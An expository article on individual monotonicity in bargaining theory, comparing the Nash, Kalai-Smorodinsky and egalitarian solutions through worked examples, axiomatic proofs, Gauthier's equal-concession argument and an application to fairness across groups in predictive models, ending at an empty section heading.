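# Individual monotonicity in bargaining: should a player with better options get a better deal?

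## The bargaining problem and what "better options" can mean

Individual monotonicity is a condition in bargaining theory, the part of game theory about parties who can all gain from an agreement but disagree over which one to make. Roughly, it requires that if the possible agreements improve for one party, while the best the other could hope for stays the same, the first party does not get less. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave the modern theory its form and proposed a rule for dividing the gains, but that rule violates the condition. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that satisfies it.

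Such a rule can predict what rational bargainers will agree on, or advise an arbitrator on what they ought to agree on. Kıbrıs (2008) distinguishes these two uses in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. Nash had prediction in mind. Whether a player with better options *should* get a better deal is a question for the arbitrator, though the mathematics is the same for both uses.

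### A barter between two people

Nash illustrated the bargaining problem with two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap their belongings but have no money. Nash assigned each object a number for its worth to Bill and a number for its worth to Jack.

| Object | Owner | Worth to Bill | Worth to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
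| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

If Bill hands over the book, he loses 2 and Jack gains 4. If Jack hands over the pen, he loses 1 and Bill gains 10. Any swap therefore gives a pair of numbers, Bill's gain and Jack's gain, which can be plotted as a point on a graph. The *feasible set* is the set of all pairs the players can reach by agreeing. The *disagreement point* is the pair they get if they don't agree, which here is (0, 0) because each keeps what he has. Either player can bring about disagreement alone by refusing, but reaching any other point in the set requires both to agree.

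The feasible set includes lotteries. In an example from Kıbrıs, a couple who cannot agree on whether to spend Sunday at the park or the cinema could toss a coin, which each of them values at the average of the two outings. Bill and Jack can do the same. Suppose Bill gives up the book, whip, ball and bat in return for the pen, toy and knife. He gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If Jack keeps the knife and the rest of the trade stands, the gains are 6 and 7. Tossing a coin for the knife gives them average gains of 9 and 6, halfway between the two trades. Because lotteries fill in the straight line between any two feasible points, the set is convex, meaning that its boundary has no dents.

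An agreement is *Pareto optimal* if no other feasible agreement makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Swapping only the pen for the box is not Pareto optimal, because it gives Bill 6 and Jack nothing, while the larger trade in which Jack keeps his knife gives Bill the same 6 and Jack 7.

The *ideal point* lists each player's highest payoff among the feasible outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point. Bill does best by trading the book and the whip for everything Jack owns, which brings him 18 and leaves Jack where he started. Jack does best by giving up only the pen and receiving everything of Bill's except the box, for which they toss a coin. This brings him 8.5, so the ideal point is (18, 8.5). It is not feasible, because the two payoffs come from different trades. Kıbrıs calls it the aspiration point.

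We cannot conclude that Bill gains more than Jack from the trade just because it is worth 12 to Bill and 5 to Jack. These numbers are utilities of the kind that von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced in their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, and they represent only how a person ranks outcomes and lotteries over outcomes. Their zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, so multiplying all of Bill's numbers by ten or adding seven to each would leave the preferences they represent unchanged. Many theorists therefore want a rule to have *scale invariance*, the requirement that the outcome not depend on the zero or the unit in which each player's utility is measured. Saying that Bill's gain is larger than Jack's requires an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgement that one person's gain in utility is larger than, smaller than or equal to another's.

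Nash's model describes a negotiation only by its feasible set and its disagreement point. Two negotiations that match in both count as the same problem and must have the same solution, whatever the parties are negotiating about. Kıbrıs reports that critics have objected to this assumption, known as welfarism. In this theory, "more options" means more pairs of utilities, which can arise without any new agreement becoming available. In one of Kıbrıs's examples, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff *t* between 0 and 1, where the Union's utility is 1 − *t* and the candidate's is *t*. Suppose the candidate becomes averse to risk, so that its utility is the square root of *t*. The feasible set grows, because the square root of a fraction is larger than the fraction, but the possible tariffs stay the same.

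### Four rules for dividing the gains

The players' utilities under an agreement are *u*₁ and *u*₂, their disagreement payoffs are *d*₁ and *d*₂, and their ideal payoffs are *a*₁ and *a*₂. The four rules below all select from the feasible agreements that leave neither player worse off than disagreement would.

The *Nash solution* is the agreement that maximises the product of the players' gains:

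(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂).

The curves along which this product is constant are hyperbolas that bow towards the disagreement point. The solution is the single point of the feasible set on the outermost curve that the set reaches. For Bill and Jack, it is the trade worth (12, 5), with a product of 60. Moving along the boundary in either direction lowers the product, to 56 at (14, 4), where Bill keeps his ball, and to 42 at (6, 7), where Jack keeps his knife. The rule is scale invariant because doubling one player's utilities doubles every product, so the same trade still has the largest product.

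The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* is the best agreement that gives every player the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) / (*a*₁ − *d*₁) = (*u*₂ − *d*₂) / (*a*₂ − *d*₂).

Graphically, the solution is the point where a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point leaves the feasible set. In the barter, the line runs from (0, 0) towards (18, 8.5) and meets the boundary at about (11.17, 5.28), where each player gets about 62% of his ideal gain. The trade is the same as under the Nash solution, except that Jack has a 14% chance of keeping the knife. This rule is also scale invariant, because changing the unit of a player's utility multiplies his gain and his ideal gain by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

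The *egalitarian solution* is the best agreement that gives every player the same utility gain over the disagreement point:

*u*₁ − *d*₁ = *u*₂ − *d*₂.

Its line leaves the disagreement point at 45 degrees, wherever the ideal point is. Bill and Jack each gain 6.75, which requires Jack to keep the knife with a probability of 87.5%. The rule is not scale invariant. Halving all of Bill's utilities doesn't change what he wants, but it lowers Jack's chance of keeping the knife to 20%. Anyone who applies the rule has to believe that a unit of Bill's utility is worth the same as a unit of Jack's. The rule can also select an agreement that isn't Pareto optimal. If the players can reach every utility pair up to (2, 1), the rule gives each of them 1, although player 1 could get 2 without player 2 getting less.

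The *weighted Nash solution* is the Nash solution with each player's gain raised to a power that stands for bargaining power:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p* × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^(1 − *p*), with *p* between 0 and 1.

The curves in the picture now tilt in favour of the player with the larger weight. When two players divide a fixed sum that both value linearly, player 1 gets the share *p*. When *p* is one half, the rule is the ordinary Nash solution. In the barter, Jack has a chance of keeping the knife only if his weight is above 5/9, and he is certain to keep it once his weight reaches 7/9.

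So three of the rules, and the fourth over a range of weights, agree about every object in Nash's table except the knife.

### What it means for options to improve

Suppose that Jack's position gets better. This could happen in at least three ways, and the theory treats them differently.

The agreements themselves may improve. Say Bill finds a kite that is worth nothing to him and 3 to Jack, and is willing to include it in a trade. Jack's ideal payoff rises from 8.5 to 11.5, but the outcome if the talks fail stays the same.

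Jack's disagreement payoff may rise instead, for example if his sister lends him her bicycle until he and Bill settle. No trade is better than before, but Jack loses less by going without one, and every rule above would measure his gain from a higher starting point.

Finally, Jack may acquire an *outside option*, a payoff he can get by leaving the talks for something else. A cousin might offer him a swap that he can accept only by giving up on Bill. In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) distinguish leaving for the best opportunity elsewhere from two other ways in which talks can fail. An outside event may break them off, or they may go on forever without agreement. Each of these endings can have its own payoffs. A striking worker's income during the strike, for instance, is separate from the wage at another firm. In their model, the outside option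 has no effect unless it beats what the player would get by staying, whereas the disagreement payoff enters the calculation from the start.

The literature often does not distinguish the last two. Rachmilevitch (2010), in *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity*, describes a player's disagreement payoff as that player's "outside option". This is harmless in a proof that uses only the disagreement point, but it can mislead in applications. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, complained that economic models had often "naively treated" outside options by using them as disagreement payoffs.

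Individual monotonicity compares two problems with the same disagreement point, so the "better options" are possible agreements rather than outside options. A common paraphrase, that a player with better options should get a better deal, can mislead, because in everyday talk about wages or house prices a person with good options is one who has another offer. The criterion does not apply to a worker whose only improvement is a rival job offer. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions also do not conflict over the effect of the disagreement payoff. Rachmilevitch shows that, leaving aside trivial problems in which both players can have their ideal payoffs at once, a player's share under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution always rises with that player's own disagreement payoff, and notes that under the Nash solution it never falls.

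The criterion covers only some changes to the agreements. It protects a player only when the other player's ideal payoff stays the same, so it doesn't cover the addition of the kite. With the kite to offer, Bill could keep more of his own things and still leave Jack no worse off, which raises Bill's ideal payoff from 18 to 20.5. The protected player's own ideal payoff does not have to rise. The agreements can improve for that player in the middle of the range while the best possible payoff stays the same.

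### Two worked examples

Both numerical cases below have the disagreement point at (0, 0). The *hull* of a list of points is the set of all points that lotteries over the list can reach.

Example A comes from Kalai and Smorodinsky, and the notes *Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution to Bargaining Problems* (2015) present it with the Nash solution's outcomes. The feasible set starts as the hull of (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.75, 0.75) and grows to the hull of (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 0.7). The ideal point is (1, 1) both times. The old corner at (0.75, 0.75) lies just inside the new boundary, which passes through (0.75, 0.775). For any positive payoff player 1 might demand, the most player 2 can get has increased. If player 1 demands 0.9, player 2's maximum rises from 0.3 to 0.73.

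Before the change, the set is symmetric with its corner on the 45-degree line, and all three unweighted rules select that corner. The Nash solution selects it because the product *u*₁*u*₂ is largest there. On the upper edge, where *u*₂ = 1 − *u*₁/3, the product is *u*₁(1 − *u*₁/3), which rises until the corner at *u*₁ = 0.75. By symmetry, the product also rises toward the corner along the other edge.

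After the change the upper edge is *u*₂ = 1 − 0.3*u*₁, and the product is *u*₁(1 − 0.3*u*₁). Its slope, 1 − 0.6*u*₁, is positive up to *u*₁ = 1, so the product is largest at the far end of the edge, (1, 0.7). The line towards the ideal point (1, 1) is also the 45-degree line, so the other two rules choose the same point. Setting *u*₁ = 1 − 0.3*u*₁ gives *u*₁ = 1/1.3, or about 0.769 for each player. Player 2's payoff rises from 0.75 to 0.769 under these two rules, but it falls from 0.75 to 0.7 under the Nash solution, which individual monotonicity forbids.

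In Example B, the feasible set starts as the unit square, the hull of (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Both players can get their ideal payoff of 1 at once, and every rule selects (1, 1). New agreements that favour player 1 then expand the set to the hull of (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 0). Player 1's ideal payoff doubles to 2, while player 2's stays at 1.

The new part of the boundary is the line *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 2, running from (1, 1) down to (2, 0). The product on this line is *u*₁(2 − *u*₁), which is largest at *u*₁ = 1, so the Nash solution does not move. The egalitarian solution does not move either, because the 45-degree line still leaves the set at (1, 1). But the line to the new ideal point (2, 1) is *u*₂ = *u*₁/2. Substituting this into the boundary equation gives 1.5*u*₁ = 2, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution shifts to (4/3, 2/3), where each player gets two thirds of their ideal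 payoff.

| Problem | Ideal point | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A, before | (1, 1) | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) |
| Example A, after | (1, 1) | (1, 0.7) | (0.769, 0.769) | (0.769, 0.769) |
| Example B, before | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Example B, after | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (4/3, 2/3) | (1, 1) |

No rule in the table violates individual monotonicity in Example B. Only player 2's ideal payoff stays the same, so the criterion requires only that player 1 not lose, and player 1 doesn't lose under any of the rules. Player 2 loses a third of a unit under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which the criterion allows.

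The drop in Example A persists when bargaining power is unequal. For any weight *p* on player 1 from 0.3 to 0.75, the weighted Nash solution moves from (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0.7), just as the unweighted one does. In Example B, it stays at (1, 1) if *p* is at most one half, and moves down the new edge to (2*p*, 2 − 2*p*) if *p* is larger. When *p* is two thirds, it reaches (4/3, 2/3), the point that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution selects without weights.

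## The case for individual monotonicity

Kalai and Smorodinsky used Example A to criticise the Nash solution, which lowers player 2's payoff from 0.75 to 0.7 when player 2's possibilities improve. According to *Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution to Bargaining Problems*, player 2 has good reason to demand more after the change. The criticism rests on the principle that players should not lose when their possibilities improve, which theorists have stated in several ways.

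### The axiom in its original and later forms

Write *g*(*x*) for the most that player 2 can get when player 1 gets at least *x*. Kalai and Smorodinsky's own version of the axiom compares two problems, *S* and *T*, that have the same disagreement point and the same ideal payoff for player 1. If *g*(*x*) is at least as high in *T* as in *S* for every *x* that player 1 might demand, then player 2 must get at least as much in *T* as in *S*. With *F*₂ for the payoff that a rule gives player 2, the condition that Rachmilevitch sets out in symbols amounts to this:

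if *a*₁(*S*) = *a*₁(*T*) and *g*ˢ(*x*) ≤ *g*ᵀ(*x*) for every *x*, then *F*₂(*S*) ≤ *F*₂(*T*).

The same holds with the players' roles swapped. In Example A, player 1's ideal payoff stays the same and the new *g* is at least as high as the old one everywhere, so the axiom applies, and the Nash solution violates it.

Later authors usually state the axiom in terms of sets. In Kıbrıs's version, if *S* lies inside *T* and every other player's ideal payoff is the same in both, the remaining player must not get less in *T*. This version works for any number of players and differs from the original only in unusual cases. The original is stated in terms of the outer edge of the feasible set, so it also covers a change that removes some poor agreements while improving the best ones. If players can always lower their payoffs down to the disagreement level, as Kıbrıs assumes, then raising the edge is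 equivalent to enlarging the set above the disagreement point.

The version with sets also makes clearer than the original wording that, with two players, a larger set gives both of them more room. In Example A, if player 2 insists on 0.7, the most that player 1 can get rises from about 0.77 to 1. Calling the change an improvement in player 2's options is therefore only half right, since player 1 could call it an improvement in their own. Whom the axiom protects depends on whose ideal payoff rises. If only player 2's rises, it protects only player 2. If neither rises, it protects both players, and if both rise, it protects neither.

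*Restricted monotonicity* requires only that no player lose when the feasible set grows and the ideal point stays the same. Any rule that satisfies individual monotonicity also satisfies this weaker axiom, since one can apply the stronger axiom to each player in turn. The Nash solution fails even the weaker axiom in Example A, where the ideal point stays at (1, 1).

Had player 1 stayed at 0.75, the new agreements would have allowed player 2 to rise to 0.775. Instead player 1 rises to 1, and part of that gain is possible only because player 2 gets less than before. Restricted monotonicity would confine the new outcome to the short stretch of boundary between (0.75, 0.775) and (0.833, 0.75), where both players get at least what they had. The axiom's main attraction is that we can see that player 2 has lost, and that the loss was avoidable, without comparing the players' utilities. The loss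 may still have been fair, since the old outcome might have been too generous to player 2 in the new circumstances. Player 2's complaint carries weight only if the old division is a proper baseline for judging the new one. Here it looks like one, because the old problem was symmetric and each player got the same.

### From four axioms to one rule

Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's axioms of Pareto optimality, scale invariance and *symmetry*, which requires that both players get the same payoff if swapping them leaves the problem unchanged. They replaced his remaining axiom, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, with individual monotonicity. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that removing agreements that were not chosen doesn't change the outcome. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, recalls that Luce and Raiffa had criticised this requirement in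 1957 because the removed agreements might all have favoured one player. In two-person problems, only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies individual monotonicity and the three axioms kept from Nash.

Half of the theorem is that the solution satisfies the axioms. Scale invariance holds because the rule compares fractions, and symmetry holds because the ideal point of a symmetric problem lies on the 45-degree line. The solution is also Pareto optimal. It is the last feasible point on the line towards the ideal point, so no agreement gives both players more. No agreement can give player 1 more and player 2 the same either, because mixing in a small chance of player 2's best agreement would then give both players more.

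The rule satisfies individual monotonicity, meaning that player 2 does not lose when the set grows and player 1's ideal payoff stays the same. The rule gives both players the same fraction of their ideal payoffs, though that fraction may change when the set grows. If the fraction does not fall, player 2 gets at least as much as before, because player 2's ideal payoff cannot have fallen. If the fraction falls, player 1 gets less than before. Player 2 must then get more, since otherwise the old agreement, which is still available, would be better for player 1 and no worse for player 2, and the new outcome would not be Pareto optimal.

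The other half is that no other rule satisfies the four axioms. Kıbrıs gives a short proof. Take any rule *F* that satisfies them and any two-person problem *S*.

1. Choose the zero and the unit of each player's utility so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1). Scale invariance allows this, because whatever *F* selects in the new units translates back into the old ones. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution now gives both players the same number, *t*. It is at least one half, because a coin toss between the players' best agreements already gives each of them that much.
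2. Build a smaller problem *T*, the hull of (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (*t*, *t*). All four points belong to *S*, so *T* lies inside *S*. Its ideal point is also (1, 1).
3. *T* is symmetric, so *F* must give both players the same payoff in it. By Pareto optimality, that payoff is the largest equal one available. Hence *F* selects (*t*, *t*) in *T*.
4. Now enlarge *T* to *S*. Neither ideal payoff changes, so monotonicity protects both players, and *F* must give each of them at least *t* in *S*.
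5. But (*t*, *t*) is Pareto optimal in *S*, so no other agreement gives both players at least *t*. Therefore *F* selects (*t*, *t*) in *S*, and this is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

In the enlarged problem of Example A, *t* is about 0.769. Comparing this problem with a symmetric problem whose corner touches the new boundary settles the outcome. That symmetric problem is slightly larger than the original, whose corner was at 0.75.

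The fourth step compares two problems with the same ideal point, so it needs only restricted monotonicity. Roth (1979), in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, observed that this is clear from Kalai and Smorodinsky's own treatment. Roth's main result is that the theorem fails with three or more players. With two players, the weaker axiom is enough, which helps the case for the rule. Someone who doubts that a higher ideal payoff deserves any protection can still accept that nobody should lose when the feasible set grows and the ideal payoffs stay the same.

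Each of the other axioms matters too. Without Pareto optimality, a rule could leave everyone at the disagreement point. Without scale invariance, the other axioms would allow the egalitarian solution in every problem where it is Pareto optimal. Without symmetry, they would allow a family of rules that Rachmilevitch describes and attributes to Peters and Tijs (1985). Each of these rules rescales the problem as in the first step above, then follows a rising curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and stops where the curve meets the boundary. A straight line gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. If player 2's fraction is instead the square of player 1's, Example A starts at about (0.79, 0.63) and ends at about (0.86, 0.74). Both players gain, as monotonicity requires, although the rule favours player 1 throughout.

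Those who find individual monotonicity unconvincing can reach the same solution another way. Rachmilevitch replaced it with two other conditions and proved that, together with symmetry, scale invariance and a slightly weaker form of Pareto optimality, they also single out the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. One is Nash's independence axiom, limited to problems with the same ideal point. The other is the property described earlier, that outside trivial problems a player's payoff always rises with that player's own disagreement payoff. The Nash solution lacks this property because it sometimes leaves the payoff unchanged. In the enlarged problem of Example A, the Nash solution stays at (1, 0.7) when player 2's disagreement payoff rises from 0 to 0.4, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution raises player 2's payoff from 0.769 to 0.8.

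The solution is older than any of these theorems. Roth credits it to Howard Raiffa, who proposed it in 1953 as a way for an impartial arbiter to settle two-player games. Crott proposed it again in 1971 based on experimental results, and Butrim, who studied it in 1976, attributed it to the Russian game theorist Germeier. Kalai and Smorodinsky showed which axioms lead to it. They described those axioms as being about "the behavior of players", whereas Raiffa had arbitration in mind, and Raiffa's reading is the one that bears on what players *should* get.

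### What the axiom does not claim

Individual monotonicity compares one player's payoff in two problems, so it does not require that the player with the higher ideal payoff get more than the other player. In the enlarged problem of Example B, the ideal point is (2, 1), and the egalitarian solution gives both players 1 without violating the axiom.

Even a grossly unfair rule can satisfy individual monotonicity. Suppose player 1 always gets their ideal payoff and player 2 gets the most that is then left. In Example A, this rule selects (1, 0) before the change and (1, 0.7) after it. Player 2 gains far more than under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but only because player 1 already has their ideal payoff and can't gain more. The rule is Pareto optimal, scale invariant and individually monotonic, and violates only symmetry. So monotonicity is at most part of an account of fair division, because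 it rules out one kind of grievance but doesn't determine how much each player should have had in the first place.

The proportionality of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution reflects the stronger idea that a player who could gain more is entitled to gain more. Proportionality follows from all the axioms together. Monotonicity and Pareto optimality tie the outcome to the ideal point, symmetry makes the division even when the two ideal payoffs are equal, and scale invariance extends that even division to problems where they are unequal. In Example B, halving the numbers on player 1's scale turns the ideal point (2, 1) into (1, 1). The rule then gives each player 2/3. Restoring the old scale turns player 1's share into 4/3. Someone who thinks the original numbers are meaningful, and that 4/3 really is twice as much as 2/3, will not regard this division as even. One can therefore accept monotonicity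 but reject proportionality by rejecting scale invariance.

The axiom also doesn't guarantee anyone better terms in the ordinary sense. In the tariff negotiation, when the candidate country becomes averse to risk, the feasible set grows and neither ideal payoff changes, so the axiom requires that neither side's utility fall. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution the candidate's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.62, but Kıbrıs calculates that the tariff it may charge falls from 0.5 to 0.38. Under the Nash solution the tariff falls further, to one third. The candidate's two utility figures come from different preferences, so the higher one isn't evidence that the candidate is better off. The complaint in Example A is clearest when the players' preferences stay the same and new agreements become available.

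### Gauthier's argument from equal concessions

The best-known moral defence of proportionality comes from the philosopher David Gauthier. His *Morals by Agreement* (1986) treats the rules of justice as the terms rational people would reach if they bargained over the benefits of living together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) explains how such theories use Nash's model. The disagreement point represents life without a social contract, the feasible set represents the contracts open to the parties, and the cooperative surplus is whatever a contract adds to life without one.

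Gauthier's bargainers start by claiming as much as they could get from cooperation without driving anyone else away, which is their ideal payoff. The claims are incompatible, so somebody has to give way. Gauthier measured how much a player gives way by the *relative concession*:

(*a*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ) / (*a*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ).

A player's relative concession is the part of the claim that the player gives up, divided by everything the player stood to gain. It is 0 for a player who gets the ideal payoff and 1 for a player who gets only the disagreement payoff. The principle of *minimax relative concession* selects the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. Since a player's relative concession is 1 minus the fraction of the ideal gain that the player receives, this agreement also makes the smallest such fraction as large as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's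 *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* confirm that the principle selects the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution when there are two players.

Gauthier argued for it on the ground that equally rational people have no reason to expect others to concede more than they would concede themselves. If one agreement requires someone to give up half of their claim, and another requires no one to give up more than a third, the person asked to give up half can point to the alternative. The argument requires no interpersonal comparison, because it compares each person's loss only with that person's own claim.

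A case that the philosopher Richard Braithwaite discussed in a 1954 lecture shows the difference this makes. Luke and Matthew compete for a limited resource. If Luke has all of it, Luke gets a utility of 1 and Matthew gets 2/9. If Matthew has all of it, Luke gets 1/2 and Matthew gets 1. If they fail to agree, Luke gets 0 and Matthew gets 1/9. They can also divide the resource, with payoffs in between. Each player's ideal payoff is 1. Disagreement is the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew, which strengthens Matthew's bargaining position.

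| Rule | Luke's share of the resource | Luke's relative concession | Matthew's relative concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1/14 | 46% | 6% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 4/11 | 32% | 32% |
| Egalitarian | 7/23 | 35% | 27% |

The encyclopedia's notes give the middle division as 4/14 for Luke and 7/14 for Matthew, but these shares don't add up to the whole resource. Calculating from the payoffs gives 4/11 and 7/11.

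Under the Nash solution, Luke gives up nearly half of what he could have gained and Matthew about a sixteenth. It is hard to see how an impartial arbiter could defend this to Luke, except by pointing out that Matthew gains more from each extra part of the resource. Luke could reply that this either compares utilities across persons or only restates the formula. Equal concessions at least give Luke and Matthew a common standard, but Luke still receives only about a third of the resource under them. Matthew's better position if the talks fail still counts in his favour, and the principle does not address whether it should.

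Example B is less favourable to Gauthier. At (1, 1), player 2 has conceded nothing and player 1 has conceded half of a claim to 2, so the principle moves the outcome to (4/3, 2/3), where each concedes a third. But player 1 could get 2 only under an agreement that leaves player 2 with nothing. Player 2 might ask why an agreement that gives them no reason to cooperate should determine what counts as a concession. The ideal point already ignores agreements that leave another player worse off than disagreement would, though Kıbrıs mentions a variant by Kalai and Rosenthal (1978) that counts those as well. Choosing which agreements to count is a moral decision that can't be derived from the formula for relative concession.

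The critics mostly attacked a different part of the theory, the claim that the principle follows from rationality. David Braybrooke, one of the earliest, responded to earlier versions of Gauthier's argument in the 1982 rejoinder *Inequalities Not Conceded Yet*, denying that there is any "uniquely attractive principle" of this kind, Gauthier's included. The rules of Peters and Tijs illustrate the difficulty. They all satisfy individual monotonicity and scale invariance, but each leads to different concessions, and only symmetry selects the equal ones. An arbiter can defend symmetry as impartiality, but Gauthier had to show that self-interested bargainers would accept it. Two perfectly rational people might still settle on unequal concessions if, for example, one of them is in less of a hurry.

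Gauthier came to accept much of this. In "Twenty-Five On", a 2013 retrospect on the book, he kept the principle under the name *maximin proportionate gain* but gave up trying to derive it from the orthodox theory of rational choice, in which each person maximises their own payoff given what the others do. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his selected writings, *Rational Deliberation*, he now held that the orthodox theory is mistaken and that a theory of Pareto optimality and cooperation should replace it. Moehler (2016), in *Orthodox rational choice contractarianism*, agrees that the orthodox theory cannot justify Gauthier's principle, but keeps the theory for societies whose members share no moral ideals and argues that it supports a rival principle there.

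The revision weakens the argument as an answer to someone who cares only about their own payoff, but does less damage to it as an account of fairness. People who already want to cooperate on terms everyone can accept have some reason to look for equal concessions, and they can use the formula to measure concessions without comparing utilities.

Anyone choosing Gauthier's principle would still have to weigh what it gives up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it lacks a property of the Nash solution called *reapplication stability*. A rule has this property if, after it has divided a good among several people, some of them can pool their shares and apply the rule again without any of them ending up worse off. The article suggests that a contract with this property might do better at preventing conflict as a society takes in new members or discovers new technologies. Under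 the Nash solution, however, the parties may not all benefit when they have more to bargain over. Neither consideration is decisive in the abstract. But new technology is the sort of change that enlarges the feasible set, and a contract under which some people lose from it will need a good explanation.

### Between equal gains and equal losses

Proportionality can also be defended on grounds of fairness, without assumptions about how rational players bargain. Two simple ideas of fairness often conflict. One is that both players should gain the same amount, which leads to the egalitarian solution. The other is that both should give up the same amount, which leads to the *equal-loss solution*, introduced by Chun in 1988. This is the best agreement at which both players fall short of their ideal payoffs by the same number of units. An arbitrator who sees merit in both ideas might want to ensure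 at least that no player gets less than the smaller of the two payoffs these solutions would give that player. Rachmilevitch (2011), in *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, calls this guarantee *minimal equity* and proves that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only scale-invariant two-person rule that provides it. With three or more players, no scale-invariant rule provides it.

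In the enlarged problem of Example B, equal gains lead to (1, 1) and equal losses to (1.5, 0.5). Minimal equity therefore requires at least 1 for player 1 and at least 0.5 for player 2. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, (4/3, 2/3), lies between these two points and meets the requirement. The Nash solution, (1, 1), also meets it here but fails in Example A. The ideal payoffs in that example are equal, so equal gains and equal losses both give each player 0.769, while the Nash solution gives player 2 only 0.7.

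To see why the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution never fails, suppose player 1 has the higher ideal payoff. Both players get the same fraction of their ideal payoffs, so player 1 gains more than player 2 but also has a larger shortfall. If equal gains gave player 1 at least as much as this solution does, player 2 would get that same amount and be strictly better off, while player 1 would be no worse off. That is impossible because the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement is Pareto optimal, so player 1 gets more than the equal-gain payoff. Similarly, player 2 gets at least the equal-loss payoff. If equal losses left player 2 with a smaller shortfall, player 1 would have that same shortfall, and both would be better off, which Pareto optimality also rules out.

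The proof that no other rule satisfies the axioms is even shorter. Rescaling one player's payoffs makes the two ideal payoffs equal. Equal gains, equal losses and equal fractions then lead to the same agreement. Minimal equity guarantees each player at least their payoff from this agreement, and since the agreement is Pareto optimal, the rule must select it. By scale invariance, the result also holds in the original units.

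The combination of requirements is puzzling, because equal gains and equal losses make sense only if the players' utilities can be compared, while scale invariance forbids the outcome from depending on any such comparison. Someone who thinks these comparisons are meaningless has no reason to care about the guarantee, while a person confident of a particular comparison needs the guarantee only under that one, and other rules may then provide it. The theorem is most useful to an arbitrator who believes that some comparison is correct but does not know which. To be sure of meeting the guarantee, the arbitrator must choose an agreement that meets it under every possible comparison. One of those comparisons makes the two players' ideal payoffs equal, and under it only the proportional agreement meets the guarantee.

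### Equal fractions in machine learning

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, apply the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to a problem in statistics. An organisation often has to use one predictive model for several groups of people, and a model that is more accurate for one group may be less accurate for another. Han and colleagues treat the groups as bargainers, each with a utility equal to the negative of the model's average error on that group. The disagreement point comes from a crude baseline, such as predicting the average income for everybody, and each group's ideal payoff comes from the model that is most accurate for it. They choose the model that maximises the smallest *relative improvement*, the fraction of the possible reduction in error that a group receives. With two groups, this is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

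The main illustration uses 2018 census survey data from North Dakota to predict workers' incomes from their age. Compared with a crude baseline, using age can reduce the error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimax regret, a standard method that corresponds to the equal-loss solution, minimises the largest shortfall from a group's best model. It gives non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement and white workers −74%, so white workers would be better off with the baseline. In absolute terms, the two groups fall short of their best models by nearly the same amount. Equalising the fractions gives both groups 57% of their possible improvement.

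North Dakota is an extreme case, but unequal potential is common. Han and colleagues examined 400 combinations of state, predictor and division of workers by race or sex. The two groups' possible improvements were within about 25% of each other in only 27% of the combinations, and differed by more than a factor of two in 26%. This inequality is their chief reason for preferring a scale-invariant rule, because they think a unit of error means something different for a group whose incomes are easy to predict than for one whose incomes are hard to predict. The argument is plausible but not compelling, because the errors are measured in a common unit, unlike the utilities in Nash's theory. In North Dakota, giving both groups the same fraction of their possible improvement gives non-white workers about ten times the absolute improvement of white workers. Whether that is fair depends on how much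 inaccurate predictions harm the people in each group.

They also favour the rule for its individual monotonicity, and point out that a more flexible class of models can harm a group under the Nash solution. They add that monotonicity "guarantees that richer function classes weakly benefit all groups", but this is too strong. Their formal statement guarantees this for a group only if the best achievable accuracy for the other group stays the same, and a richer class will often improve that too. A richer class that fits one group much better could then reduce the other group's accuracy, just as player 2 loses under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in Example B.

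Han and colleagues do not recommend their criterion for every purpose, and advise practitioners to decide first which axioms matter in their setting. They recommend the egalitarian solution for those who care more about strong monotonicity than about scale invariance. Strong monotonicity requires that no group lose when the feasible set grows in any way.

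## The case for the Nash solution

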